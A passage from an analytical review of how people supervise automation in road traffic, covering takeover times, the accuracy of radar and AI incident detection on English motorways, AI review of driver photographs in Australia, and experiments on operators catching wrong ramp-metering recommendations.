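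Drivers need to know more than how many cars are nearby. In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a stop. They had to choose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or not take over. After watching for 9 seconds, they chose correctly in only 75% of the clips with a hazard. In the 1-second clips, the hazard seemed to reduce people's awareness by keeping them from checking the rear-view mirror.

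Drivers can physically take over much sooner than this. Lu cites studies that found takeover times as short as one second, and another in which drivers reacted quickly with their hands while their awareness was still impaired. A fast takeover is therefore poor evidence that the driver understands the situation.

The figure of 7 to 12 seconds is probably too short for a real takeover. The people watching the clips knew that questions were coming and had nothing else to do, while a driver may have been reading for half an hour. An earlier warning can help. In a simulator study with 41 drivers, Lu tested a request to watch the road 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, a second signal told the driver to take over. Drivers looked at the road after the early request and took over better than drivers who got only the takeover signal.

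Control-room operators may need far longer than drivers because they have to find out about things that no longer show on any screen, such as which colleague has called a recovery truck. Even changes on the screen are easy to miss. St John writes that finding the changes after an interruption is "surprisingly difficult" and that most displays give little or no help.

Designers should therefore base what they ask of an operator partly on how much time the operator needs. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if a process could be left for several minutes while the operator found out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

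### Supervising cars and drones

An operator may also have to supervise several kinds of vehicle, and awareness may be harder to maintain for some than for others. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Participants used camera screens, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or both. The vehicle moved by itself for about ten seconds, a tone sounded, and up to three other vehicles then converged on it. Participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order, then rated their own awareness on the longer version of SART.

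With screens alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. This gap comes entirely from the demand ratings, which SART subtracts. Without them, the scores would be nearly equal, at about 33.0 for the car and 33.3 for the drone, because people reported understanding the drone less but giving it more attention.

The vest result is open to a similar doubt. When people monitored the drone using only the vest, with the screens off, their average awareness rating rose from 16.0 to 21.5. They may have felt less burdened without knowing more. The researchers analysed only the ratings, not how accurately people reported the hazards.

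The experiment had no manual-control condition, so it can't show whether automation lowered participants' awareness. Participants also had no time to become inattentive, because a tone announced every hazard after a few seconds. The experiment does show that people found the drone much more demanding than the car, so staff who move from monitoring cars to monitoring drones may not be able to handle as many at once.

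### Does better automation make takeovers fail?

Endsley has claimed that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know and to take over successfully when needed. She calls this the automation conundrum.

Better automation could still be safer overall. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its operators rescue the situation 90 times, which leaves ten accidents. An improved version fails only ten times a year, but its operators, now out of practice, rescue only five of those situations. Accidents halve even though the takeover success rate drops from 90% to 50%. But managers may keep assuming a 90% success rate and expect one accident a year from the improved version instead of five.

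The lumberjack meta-analysis addresses only half of Endsley's claim, because it compared degrees of automation, not levels of reliability. Accident records can't easily settle the half about reliability. Engineers tend to fix the simpler faults first, so the failures that remain in a very reliable system may be the hardest to handle. Takeovers would then fail more often even if operators were as aware as before.

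A better test would give everyone the same training and the same final failure, but randomly assign them to automation that fails once in 10, 100 or 1,000 cases. Just before the final failure, the experimenter would pause the task and ask people what was happening. If those with the most reliable automation knew as much and took over as successfully as the others, the result would count strongly against the claim. If they knew as much but took over less successfully, Endsley's practical warning would still hold, but lost awareness would not be the reason.

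Such a test would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of successful takeovers from 80% to 60%. Few researchers could recruit that many nuclear operators.

A single session also could not test whether operators lose skill through lack of practice, because that takes months. A road authority could test this by randomly assigning half its operators to manage incidents without the automation for part of each week, then giving all the operators the same simulated failure a year later. If those who had only monitored the automation did just as well as the others, that would be good evidence against Bainbridge's premise that skill fades without use.

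## How do road-traffic control rooms handle automated detection?

Operators in a road-traffic control room learn of incidents from automatic alerts, phone calls and radio messages, and sometimes they see the trouble on camera first. How they treat an alert depends on how often earlier alerts were right and on what else they have to do when it arrives.

### Responding to an incident in Grenoble

Starke, Baber and colleagues (2017), in *Workflows and individual differences during visually guided routine tasks*, studied operators in a control room in Grenoble, France. On one day, five of the room's six operators, all with at least five years in the job, wore eye-tracking glasses. Two of them dealt with real breakdowns, a lorry near an exit (15 minutes) and a motorbike (six minutes). The other three were given a pretend call about an object in the road, because the researchers couldn't feed a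 recorded scenario into a working control room.

Each operator sat at an arc of five monitors. Four showed the incident log, a map of the road network, the picture from a camera that the operator could steer, and a second schematic display. The fifth was for general use and had internet access. About five metres away, operators could see a bank of eight camera pictures, which they could also control from the desk, and a large projection of 16 fixed camera views.

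From watching the operators and talking to them, their managers and staff elsewhere, the researchers divided the job into seven subgoals. They didn't test anyone's internal task model, but the subgoals clearly differ in how much they demand of it:

| Subgoal | What the operator does | Lasting knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive notification | Checks that the source is credible and opens a log | Which sources tend to be right |
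| 2. Determine type | Classifies the incident, for example as an accident or an obstacle | What each type looks like |
| 3. Determine location | Finds the incident on a camera or the map | Which camera shows which piece of road |
| 4. Determine impact | Judges the effect on safety, journey times and congestion | How such incidents develop in this weather and traffic |
| 5. Initiate response | Changes signs, limits access to the road or calls for help | Which response fits which situation |
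| 6. Monitor compliance | Checks that drivers obey the signs | How traffic should react to them |
| 7. Close the log | Records that the incident is over | Little, once the road is clear |

Operators need the task model most when judging an incident's impact, because they have to work out what will happen next. Experience seems to make this quicker. In the researchers' example plans, judging an unfamiliar incident takes at least twice as many steps as judging a familiar one.

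To help the operator choose a response, the software lists options for each type of incident, and the operator can accept its suggestion or pick another. An operator who has recorded the wrong type will presumably get the wrong options. Operators can't write their own messages for the road signs, so if no approved text fits, they have to ask other agencies to approve a new one. Experiments with ramp metering, which uses traffic lights to control entry to a motorway, have tested whether people notice when a machine's suggestion is wrong.

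The operators located incidents in two ways. Some picked a camera near the reported place, looked for the incident, and then recorded the camera's location and the nearest exit. Others worked out the most likely location on the map and then chose a camera to confirm it. Starting with the camera can lead to the mistake Harun made in the American traffic centre, where he entered the camera's location instead of the incident's. Operators who start with the map have a prediction to check, but if it is wrong, they will be viewing a stretch of road without the incident. Starke and colleagues didn't measure which strategy was more accurate.

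The eye trackers showed large differences between operators. One spent 24% of the viewing time on the map, while none of the others spent more than 7%. One followed the traffic mostly on the desk monitor and hardly looked at the bank of eight pictures, which the others used a good deal. Nobody looked at the 16-picture projection for long, though one operator saw the motorbike there. All five kept returning to the incident log, which accounted for 19% to 30% of each operator's separate looks.

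Designers can't assume that every operator will soon see an alert on the map, and the log looks like a safer place for it. This is only a suggestion, because the study covered five operators and three different incidents. The researchers warn that their results may not generalise, and they couldn't return for more data because the control room later changed its layout.

An automatic detector alerts the operator to a possible incident and suggests its type and location. The operator still has to confirm both and do everything after that. A false alert therefore takes the operator at least as long as finding the right camera and looking.

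### How loops, radar and cameras find incidents

An inductive loop is a coil of wire in the road surface that detects the metal of passing vehicles. A computer can use it to measure traffic flow, speed and occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the loop. If a car breaks down between two loops, occupancy usually rises at the loop behind it, where traffic queues, and falls at the loop ahead. Detection algorithms check for such changes. The California algorithm of 1976, for example, compared occupancy with thresholds based on past traffic.

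Loops detect an incident by its effect on traffic, so they can miss incidents on quiet roads and mistake ordinary queues for incidents. They are also slow. In *Situational Awareness for Transportation Management*, a review for California's transport department, Rindt (2018) reports that thresholds strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate at 2% or less led to delays of six to eight minutes. Control rooms could usually learn of the incident sooner in other ways. The delay matters because, by one estimate Rindt cites, the chance of a second crash grows by roughly 2.8% for each minute the first incident remains a hazard.

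The false-alarm rate here is the share of checks that produce a false alarm, so an algorithm that checks the road often can raise many false alarms even at a tiny rate. If it checks 100 stretches of road every 30 seconds, it makes 288,000 checks a day. The table applies this number to two algorithms that Chung and Rosalion tested in 1999. The last column is only an illustration, because the rates may depend on how often the algorithms ran in the original tests.

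| Algorithm | Incidents detected | False alarms per check | Average delay | False alarms a day in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 8 | 71% | 0.005% | 8.9 minutes | 14 |
| Neural network | 97% | 0.176% | 5.2 minutes | 507 |

The neural network finds more incidents and finds them sooner, but gives 35 times as many false alarms. Chung and Rosalion proposed an index for such choices:

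**index = (share of incidents missed)^m × (false-alarm rate)^n × (average delay)^p**

A lower index is better, and the exponents reflect how much each fault matters. If all three exponents are 1, the California algorithm scores 0.29 × 0.005 × 8.9 = 0.013 and the neural network scores 0.03 × 0.176 × 5.2 = 0.027, so the California algorithm does better. If m, the exponent for misses, is 2 because misses are especially dangerous, the scores become 0.0037 and 0.0008, and the neural network does better. The formula doesn't specify which exponents a road authority should use. Rindt found that very few American traffic centres used automatic detection in practice, because of false alarms.

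Radar can detect a stopped vehicle directly. A roadside unit sends out radio waves and picks up their reflections, so it works in the dark and doesn't need other traffic to slow down first. The Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in 2023, describes several of its weaknesses. The English system used to raise multiple alerts for vehicles standing in an ordinary queue, until engineers changed the software to filter these out. Growing vegetation can block a radar's view, and in 2023 National Highways had no robust way to detect this. It had also recorded 2,331 radar faults, which lasted 5.3 days on average, though the system as a whole was still available about 99% of the time.

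Video software analyzes camera images to detect incidents. Some systems check marked zones of the image for changes, much as a loop detects vehicles at one spot on the road. Others track each vehicle from frame to frame, often by comparing the current image with one of the empty road. Early versions performed poorly with glare, shadows, shaking cameras and heavy traffic, in which one vehicle hides another.

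Unlike loops, cameras can cover hard shoulders and emergency areas, but their range is short. PIARC's rule of thumb is that a camera can detect incidents up to 20 times its height away, so one on a 15-metre mast covers about 300 metres. PIARC expects a reliable system to detect 95% of vehicles that stop outdoors and 98% of those that stop in tunnels, where the lighting is steadier and there is no fog or low sun.

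### How accurate are the alerts on English motorways?

National Highways tests its radar once a year. Staff review 24 hours of recorded camera footage from each scheme (a stretch of motorway with its own radar system) and compare the stopped vehicles they see with the radar's alerts.

The figures for 2022 come from Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'*, and the newest from the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026):

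| Year | Detection rate (share of stopped vehicles found) | False discovery rate (share of alerts that were false) | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 67.5% | 63.8% to 83.5%, depending on the region | 43 to 65 seconds in four of five regions |
| 2023 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 seconds |
| 2024 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds |
| 2025 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds |

In 2025 the testers saw 926 stopped vehicles across 25 schemes. The radar detected 786 of them and missed 140. It detected 88% of the 786 within 20 seconds, which is about 75% of all the stopped vehicles.

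National averages can hide poor results on particular roads. In the 2023 tests, according to Highways Magazine, the worst scheme detected only 66% of stopped vehicles, and the worst result for detection within 20 seconds was 47%. Results for single schemes are uncertain. In 2025, one stretch of the M1 had a detection rate of 76%, below the 80% target, but this was based on 29 stops, and two more detections would have put it above the target.

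The large improvement between 2022 and 2023 is partly due to a change in method. The testers began to leave out "unverified" alerts, those whose footage wasn't good enough to check everything they wanted to measure, usually because the camera had been pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped. In 2023 this removed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts (85%), leaving 564.

The Office of Rail and Road explains why the testers left out alerts that the camera could show only after an operator had turned it. If the camera then found a stationary car, the alert was very probably right, but an empty road didn't prove it wrong, because most stops are short and the car might have left. Counting the cars as hits and ignoring the empty roads would have overstated the radar's accuracy, while counting the empty roads as false alarms would have understated it. Leaving out both is sensible, but it means that the 6% describes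 only a small minority of the alerts operators received.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the improvement was real. On three pilot schemes, National Highways applied both the old and the new method to data from before and after its software changes, and performance improved under both. The regulator's staff also visited a control room in both years and saw far fewer false alerts on the second visit. National Highways later examined unverified events from five of the schemes it tested in 2023 and all 12 it tested in 2024, and found detection rates similar to those for verified events. This result is more reassuring about missed vehicles than about false alerts.

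The denominator for 2023 is also unclear. The regulator's report for that year describes the 564 cases as alerts, while its next report describes them as stopped vehicles. The two aren't interchangeable, because a detection rate has to include stopped vehicles that produced no alert.

Operators can have many alerts to check even when few are false. The 3,850 alerts in the 2023 tests average about 183 per scheme in 24 hours, or one every eight minutes, and a control room may look after several schemes. Most of the alerts were probably true but not urgent. Of the stops that the testers could verify, 80% were in emergency areas beside the road and 20% were in live lanes. The operator has to check each alert to find out where the vehicle has stopped. On its visit, the regulator saw operators turn a camera onto the vehicle within a few seconds, so this check can be quick.

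National Highways is also trialling AI software that finds stopped vehicles in camera footage. So far, it has tested the software mainly for checking the radar, not for alerting operators. In 2023 the company reported that the software performed about as well as people reviewing the footage. According to the Office of Rail and Road, by March 2025 National Highways had run successful trials on footage from the M6 but was still analysing the software's accuracy and reliability. During 2025 the company continued to investigate whether video analysis could extend the radar tests beyond 24 hours.

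The regulator's reports on these trials don't give a detection rate or a false discovery rate, so nobody can use them to compare the software with radar. Using the AI video software to check radar could also distort the radar's figures, because a correct radar alert would count as false if the software missed the stopped car. People would still need to review a sample of the footage, including footage in which neither system detected anything.

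### When do false alarms harm operators?

Researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute studied automated detection in a simulated traffic management centre. In their first experiment, operators performed better with a detection system that alerted them quickly and had relatively high rates of both hits and false alarms. When the researchers then raised both rates further, performance improved again, and they found no evidence that the extra false alarms harmed performance or increased workload.

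This seems to conflict with James and colleagues' warning to the European road directors that excessive false alarms make operators distrust the technology and disengage from it. Their evidence came from published research and interviews, so they didn't vary the number of false alarms or measure how operators' performance changed.

Both findings can be true. In the simulator, the system gave more false alarms but also found more incidents. A real system can give many false alarms and still miss many incidents. In 2022 the English radar missed about a third of stopped vehicles, and in every region most of its alerts were false, so operators had extra work without the benefit of better detection.

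Whether a more sensitive setting is worthwhile also depends on how long each alert takes to check. Suppose the setting finds nine more stopped vehicles a day but adds 90 false alarms. If an operator can dismiss each false alarm in 20 seconds, checking them all takes half an hour, which seems worthwhile for nine vehicles. If the nearest camera is broken and each check takes three minutes, it takes four and a half hours.

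Distrust may also take time to develop. People in an experiment know they are there to respond to alerts and will probably keep doing so for the whole session. After months of false alarms, an operator may start to check late or not at all. A road authority could test this by giving control rooms different numbers of false alarms for several months, keeping the hit rate and the speed of the alerts the same, and recording how quickly operators check. The Georgia Tech experiments raised hits and false alarms together, so they can't isolate the effect of false alarms. Their result supports accepting some false alarms in exchange for more hits, but only within the range tested.

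### Reviewing photographs of drivers

Some Australian states use AI to find drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt. Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, the AI picks out possible offences, and people decide whether to fine the driver.

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the AI in that state's programme made 208.4 million assessments in 2024. This exceeds the number of vehicles because the AI can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seat belt. The AI filtered out 98.7% of the assessments and left 2.7 million for staff at the company that runs the system. The state's revenue office then reviewed possible offences again before issuing fines. It issued 114,000 fines that year, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

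That is about four fines for every 100 assessments that people reviewed. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about the other 96, since a reviewer may reject a photograph because it is too unclear to prove anything. The auditors also explain that reviewing so many assessments lets people check more of the AI's output while its accuracy is being improved. Still, so many rejections would be intolerable in a traffic control room. The regulator demanded urgent improvements when between 64% and 84% of the English radar's alerts were false. The Australian reviewers can work through a much higher share of rejections because a photograph doesn't change before they get to it.

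These figures can't show how many offences the AI missed among the 205.7 million assessments it filtered out. Privacy rules can make misses harder to count. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), by Victoria's state auditor, VAGO, describes a similar programme in which the AI automatically deletes images that don't appear to show an offence. The law there normally requires deletion within 24 hours, but lets the programme's operators keep images for up to six months if they need them for monitoring. They could use this exception to have people check a random sample of the images the AI rejected.

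In Victoria, a contractor's staff review the flagged images in several stages, and then the police decide whether to issue a fine. VAGO concluded that this process was working as intended, but it also found that the responsible department relied on the contractor's own data for some of its 21 performance indicators without checking that the data were accurate. A process that works as intended may still let mistakes through. Mixing in photographs for which the right answer is already known could show how often reviewers make them.

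The Queensland Audit Office likewise found useful safeguards, including weekly audits and regular feedback to the company about the AI's performance. But the transport department hadn't completed a full ethical risk assessment, so it couldn't know whether it had identified all the risks. The auditors list inadequate human involvement in the decisions among the risks.

Supervising a live detection system involves more than reviewing photographs, so the success of such a programme does not show that people can supervise a live system equally well. The reviewer has to decide what a picture shows and whether that is an offence, which in terms of Endsley's levels requires perception and comprehension but hardly any projection. The operator also has to find the right camera, work out whether the situation has changed since the alert, and predict what the traffic will do.

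Reviewers also have more time, and can usually take another minute without putting anyone in danger. Their time is still limited: Queensland's 2.7 million reviews come to about 7,400 a day, and one of the Victorian contractor's performance indicators is how long it takes to pass images to the police. After the first review, a second person can look at exactly the same evidence, whereas on the motorway the car may have gone by the time a colleague looks. The second review helps to catch wrongful accusations, but it can't recover an offence that the first reviewer dismissed.

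The operator has one advantage over the reviewer, because the operator can use evidence that the detector didn't. The reviewer sees the same photograph as the AI, so a reflection that looks like a phone may fool both.

It is also safer for a reviewer to reject a doubtful photograph than for an operator to reject a doubtful alert. A wrongly rejected photograph at worst lets a guilty driver escape a fine, but a wrongly rejected alert may leave someone in a stationary car in fast traffic.

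## How well do people catch wrong traffic recommendations?

In ramp metering, traffic lights on a motorway's entry ramps control the rate at which cars join. Letting in too many cars jams the motorway, while letting in too few builds up a queue on the ramp. Software can recommend a faster or slower rate for each ramp, and an operator can check the recommendation against on-screen traffic data before accepting it.

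*Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) describes three experiments on how well people catch wrong traffic recommendations, which were part of a European project that worked with the Grenoble control room. Participants usually rejected advice that didn't fit the traffic data, but most students in the first experiment accepted advice even when the screen mixed up two ramps.

### The rule and the screen

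Participants in the first experiment needed two facts about a ramp. The rate is how many cars the lights let through per second, and the density is how many cars are waiting. Morar taught them a simple rule:

- If the rate is low and the density is high, increase the rate.
- If the rate is high and the density is low, decrease it.
- Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

For example, if a long line of cars is waiting and the lights let few through, the rate should go up. If the line is long but the rate is already high, it should stay the same. The rule ignores traffic on the motorway, so a real operator who followed it could send more cars into a jam.

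The screen had four panels. One was a graph of the ramp's density and rate, with the latest readings as the largest bubbles. Another was a map of the roads around the ramp, and a third was a diagram of 17 ramps. The fourth showed the computer's recommendation and two buttons, "accept" and "challenge".

All four panels should concern the same ramp, but in a real system they might not. If the software is slow to calculate, its recommendation for one ramp could appear beside the graph for another. *What You See Is What You Do*, in which Morar, Baber and colleagues describe the design of this interface, already included a plan to compare how people respond when the panels agree and when they conflict.

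### Good advice for the wrong ramp

In the first experiment, participants had to accept a recommendation only if it followed the rule and all four panels showed the same ramp. They saw 32 screens in random order, eight of each type in this table:

| Same ramp in all panels? | Advice follows the rule? | Correct response | Response of someone who checks only the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
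| Yes | No | Challenge | Challenge |
| No | Yes | Challenge | **Accept** |
| No | No | Challenge | Challenge |

Someone who never compared the panels would still answer 24 of the 32 screens (75%) correctly. Only the third row shows whether a person compared them.

Three experts from the Grenoble control room scored 97%, 100% and 97%. Morar also tested 17 engineering students but excluded one who had misunderstood the task. Three of the other 16 did as well as the experts, and 13 scored 95% or less. These 13 were good at rejecting advice that broke the rule. But when the advice followed the rule and the panels showed different ramps, they rejected it on only about one screen in eight on average.

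A student who accepted the other seven wrong recommendations and the eight sound ones would have accepted 15, nearly half of them wrong. On a real road, each wrong one could have changed the lights at a ramp because of traffic somewhere else.

The standard deviation was 2.4 screens, which is very large for an average of one, so most of the weaker students probably rejected none of these screens while one or two rejected many. This pattern looks more like leaving out a step altogether than occasional carelessness.

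Morar divided the students by their scores, so the weaker group was bound to do worse on something. Their errors were mostly of one type, which is the informative result. The experts' advantage is harder to interpret. If experts were no better than students, all three would finish among the top six of the 19 people only about 2% of the time. But there were only three experts, and ramp metering was new to them too, so practice at it can't explain their scores. Years of matching cameras to places may have taught them to check locations, though the experiment didn't test this.

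### What the students looked at

Seven students, five weaker and two stronger, wore eye-tracking glasses. Both groups usually looked at all or nearly all of the panels. The stronger students divided their time fairly evenly between the graph, the map and the diagram of ramps. The weaker ones spent much more time on the graph, which they needed for the rule, than on the map and the diagram, which they needed only for comparing ramps.

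The weaker students therefore seem to have glanced at the ramp information without comparing it. Similarly, drivers at real junctions looked at many road users whom they later failed to recognise.

The tracker also counted how often people moved their eyes from one panel to another. The weaker students switched panels about five times per screen, whatever the type of response. The stronger students switched about seven times before correctly accepting a recommendation, but only twice before wrongly accepting one. Morar suggests that the stronger students adapted their strategy to the case. But these three students made only one error in total, so the figure for wrong acceptances can come from only one screen.

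Morar offers several explanations for why the students didn't make this check. They may have expected the computer to make mistakes in choosing the rate, which is hard, but not in something as simple as using data for the right ramp. Or they may have stopped looking once the advice agreed with the graph. Radiologists make a similar mistake, called satisfaction of search, when they find one abnormality in an X-ray and overlook a second.

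A more mundane explanation is that some students forgot or misunderstood the instruction to compare ramp numbers. They had only two practice screens. Morar didn't pause the task to ask what they had noticed, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. A freeze probe, which pauses the task for questions, could do so by asking which ramp each panel had shown. A student who answered correctly but had accepted the advice would have noticed the mismatch without acting on it, and would need a reminder of the rule more than a clearer display.

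Long experience with a reliable machine can't be the reason, because the whole experiment took between two and five minutes and half the recommendations broke the rule. Half the screens also had mismatched panels, so it was well worth checking for mismatches. Mismatches would presumably be much rarer in a real control room, so operators would have less reason to look for them.

### Changing the computer's reliability

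In the second experiment, 23 undergraduates worked through 128 trials in about an hour, and Morar analysed the 19 who had attempted every condition. Participants now chose what to do with the lights instead of accepting or challenging a recommendation. The computer was right on 25% of the trials in one half and 81% in the other. Morar counted it as right only if its advice followed the rule and the panels matched.

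Participants saw the computer's answer before giving their own in half the trials and after giving it in the other half. In half the trials, Morar also had participants give a reason for their decision, and the computer displayed a reason too. Once both answers were on the screen, participants chose which one to submit, and they never learned whether they had been right.

| | Computer right 25% of the time | Computer right 81% of the time |
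|---|---|---|
| Participants' average accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Median agreement with the computer | 25% | 81.25% |
| Average time, decision only | 6.5 seconds | 6.6 to 7.6 seconds |
| Average time, decision and reason | 10.0 to 10.8 seconds | 10.0 to 10.6 seconds |

The difference in accuracy between the two levels of reliability was not statistically significant, and reliability didn't affect decision times either.

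Giving reasons raised the median decision time from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds without improving accuracy, although Morar had expected it to make people think twice and answer more accurately. When the more reliable computer answered first, median accuracy was 93.75% with reasons and 100% without them, a difference of one error in 16 trials. Some participants said afterwards that they had treated filling in the form as a separate job. But the experiment can't show whether the harm came from filling in the form or from reading the computer's reason, because participants always did both.

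The evidence on whether the person or the computer should answer first is contradictory. The thesis reports that the order made no difference, but *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017), an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, states that it affected performance. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for either view. It is also a weak test of Srivastava and colleagues' earlier finding that people who see the conditions first are less likely to follow wrong advice, because Morar's participants could see the traffic data in both orders and only the timing of the computer's answer changed.

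### Did participants trust the better computer too much?

Morar and Baber conclude that people working with the more reliable computer tended to accept its suggestion even when it was wrong, which would be over-reliance. The thesis's main evidence is that participants' agreement rose from 25% to 81.25% as the computer improved.

An operator who never made a mistake would produce the same figures. The more reliable computer was right in 13 of the 16 trials in each set, so a perfect operator would agree with it 81.25% of the time. Someone who copied all of the computer's answers would agree 100% of the time. The thesis acknowledges that fully correct answers would give the same figures, but still treats agreement as a sign of reliance.

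It also points out that the top quarter of agreement scores were above 85%. This is weak evidence, because Morar removed unusually slow trials before the analysis. If one trial with wrong advice was removed for a participant, a perfect operator would agree in 13 of the remaining 15 trials, or 87%.

The accuracy scores are still consistent with some over-reliance. In 100 trials with the more reliable computer, about 19 recommendations were wrong and participants made about six errors. If every error came from accepting wrong advice, they accepted about a third of it. By the same reasoning, they accepted at most 13% of the less reliable computer's wrong advice. Both figures are upper limits, so the true shares could be equal. Morar would have to report agreement separately for the trials with wrong advice to show whether they differ.

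Comparing trials by the order of answers is a better test of whether participants copied the computer. In half the trials, they answered before seeing the computer's answer, so they couldn't copy it. Copying in the other half should have raised their agreement with the computer, but the thesis found no such difference. With 19 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the result is evidence against widespread copying.

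Participants were also more likely to submit the computer's answer when the computer was more reliable. But their own answer matched the more reliable computer's far more often, and when the two match, it makes no difference which one a person submits. The median participant submitted their own answer every time at both levels of reliability.

In the second experiment, Morar didn't measure how much participants checked the computer. Even if they checked the more reliable computer less, that alone wouldn't be over-reliance. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) uses models of how people search for information to argue that it makes sense to adapt one's strategy to how reliable the information is.

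### Two layouts

The third experiment compared two versions of a newer screen. The 24 participants had no experience of traffic management, and each completed 60 trials. The computer was right 20%, 50% or 80% of the time.

Morar also changed the rule to take account of the motorway. The rate at a ramp had to be low if the motorway nearby was congested, and high if the motorway was clear and cars were overflowing the ramp. Participants could consult a table of correct responses throughout, so the task hardly tested their memory of the rule.

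In one layout, a map showed where the motorway was congested, while a separate window showed the rate and density at each ramp. Participants had to click to see a camera picture. The other layout showed the rates and densities on the map beside the ramps, and the camera picture switched automatically to the place the participant was dealing with.

| | Separate windows | Combined map |
|---|---|---|
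| Median time per decision | 14.3 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Median time before pressing "Act" | 7.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Median time from "Act" to submitting | 5.9 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Median accuracy | 95% | 90% |

Participants made decisions about 30% faster with the combined map and rated it more usable. Pressing "Act" brought up the possible answers, so Morar interprets the time before the press as gathering information and the time after it as checking and responding. But people using the combined map could have pressed the button early and kept looking, so the division may not be so clear.

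Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the layouts. Median accuracy with the combined map was 95% when the computer was most reliable and 85% when it was least reliable, while reliability had no significant effect on accuracy with separate windows. Morar suggests that putting everything in one place may make people less critical of the computer, and proposes using separate windows when the automation is unreliable.

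This conclusion is risky because a significant effect with one layout and a non-significant one with the other doesn't prove that the layouts differ. The two effects may be nearly the same size. Testing the idea would require comparing them directly. The proposal would also be hard to carry out, since a system working from bad data may not detect that it is unreliable.

The third experiment didn't include mismatched panels, so it can't show whether the combined map would have helped the weaker students in the first experiment. It plausibly would have, because a rate drawn beside its ramp is hard to mistake for another ramp's. But if the software attached the wrong data to a ramp, a combined map could hide the mistake by removing the labels that would have revealed it.

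Morar again found that participants' agreement with the computer closely followed its reliability, and argued that they could sense how reliable it was without being told. He noted that they weren't perfectly accurate, so their agreement could in principle have been very different. But we can calculate how often equally accurate people would agree with the computer if they ignored it.

Suppose the computer gives 100 recommendations, of which 20 are right, and a person who never reads them answers correctly 84% of the time. That person will agree with about 17 of the 20 right recommendations simply by being correct. On the other 80 they will make about 13 errors. Since there are two wrong answers to choose from, about six of those errors will happen to match the computer's. The total is 23 agreements out of 100. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for all three levels:

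| Computer right | Average accuracy | Observed agreement | Expected agreement if people ignored the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 24% | 23% |
| 50% | 86% | 49% | 47% |
| 80% | 92% | 78% | 74% |

The observed figures are only slightly higher than those for people who ignored the advice, so they are weak evidence that participants sensed the computer's reliability. The advice probably had some effect, because accuracy rose with the computer's reliability, whereas people who ignored the advice should have done equally well at every reliability level.

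These figures also limit how much participants can have over-relied on the computer. At the highest level, 20 of every 100 recommendations were wrong, and participants made about eight errors. They agreed with the computer slightly less than 80 times, so they must have rejected right recommendations at least as often as they accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong recommendations therefore accounted for at most half of the errors, or about four of the 20 wrong recommendations.

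### Do two heads do better than one?

Morar wanted to know whether a person and a computer decide together the way two people do. The theory came from *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). In that study, pairs of people briefly saw two displays, one of which contained a faint target. Each person decided alone which display contained the target. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

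The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is high if the person's answers change sharply with small changes in the target. They found that they could predict a pair's sensitivity from those of its members, *s*₁ and *s*₂, by assuming that the members told each other how confident they were:

**pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2**

If the members have sensitivities of 10 and 8, the pair's sensitivity is 18 ÷ 1.41 = 12.7, which is higher than either member's. If they have sensitivities of 10 and 3, the pair's is only 9.2, so the stronger member would do better alone. The model gives both members' confidence equal weight, so a much weaker partner adds more noise than information. A pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker member has more than about 41% of the stronger member's sensitivity.

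Further experiments supported the theory. Pairs benefited from working together even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. But when they could exchange only their choices, they did no better than their better member.

*Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) later tested whether conversation could be replaced by the psychologist Asher Koriat's rule of always following the more confident person. Among 29 pairs, the rule worked as well as conversation when the two members were about equally good at the task. When they weren't, conversation worked better, partly because people considered how reliable each other's confidence was.

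Morar uses the theory to explain the weaker students in the first experiment, suggesting that they did worse because they worked with a computer that was right only 25% of the time. This explanation fits the results poorly. If the computer had influenced them this way, they should have accepted bad advice, but they usually rejected advice that broke the rule. They failed when the advice followed the rule but the panels didn't match, which is better explained by the students not checking whether the panels matched.

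The second experiment's results seem closer to Morar's predictions. Morar predicted accuracy of 95% to 100% with the better computer and less than 95% with the worse one. The averages were 94% and 90%, but the difference between them wasn't significant. Giving reasons, which Morar meant as a substitute for conversation, didn't help.

The comparison with the theory is also incomplete because nobody did the task without a computer. The participants were more accurate than the computer alone, even when the computer was right 81% of the time. Morar takes this as support for the idea that two heads are better than one, but the participants might have scored just as well without it. *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, a later study of fraud detection by Starke and Baber, did include an unaided condition. But all 36 participants completed it before they worked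 with the decision aid, so any improvement with the aid could have come partly from practice.

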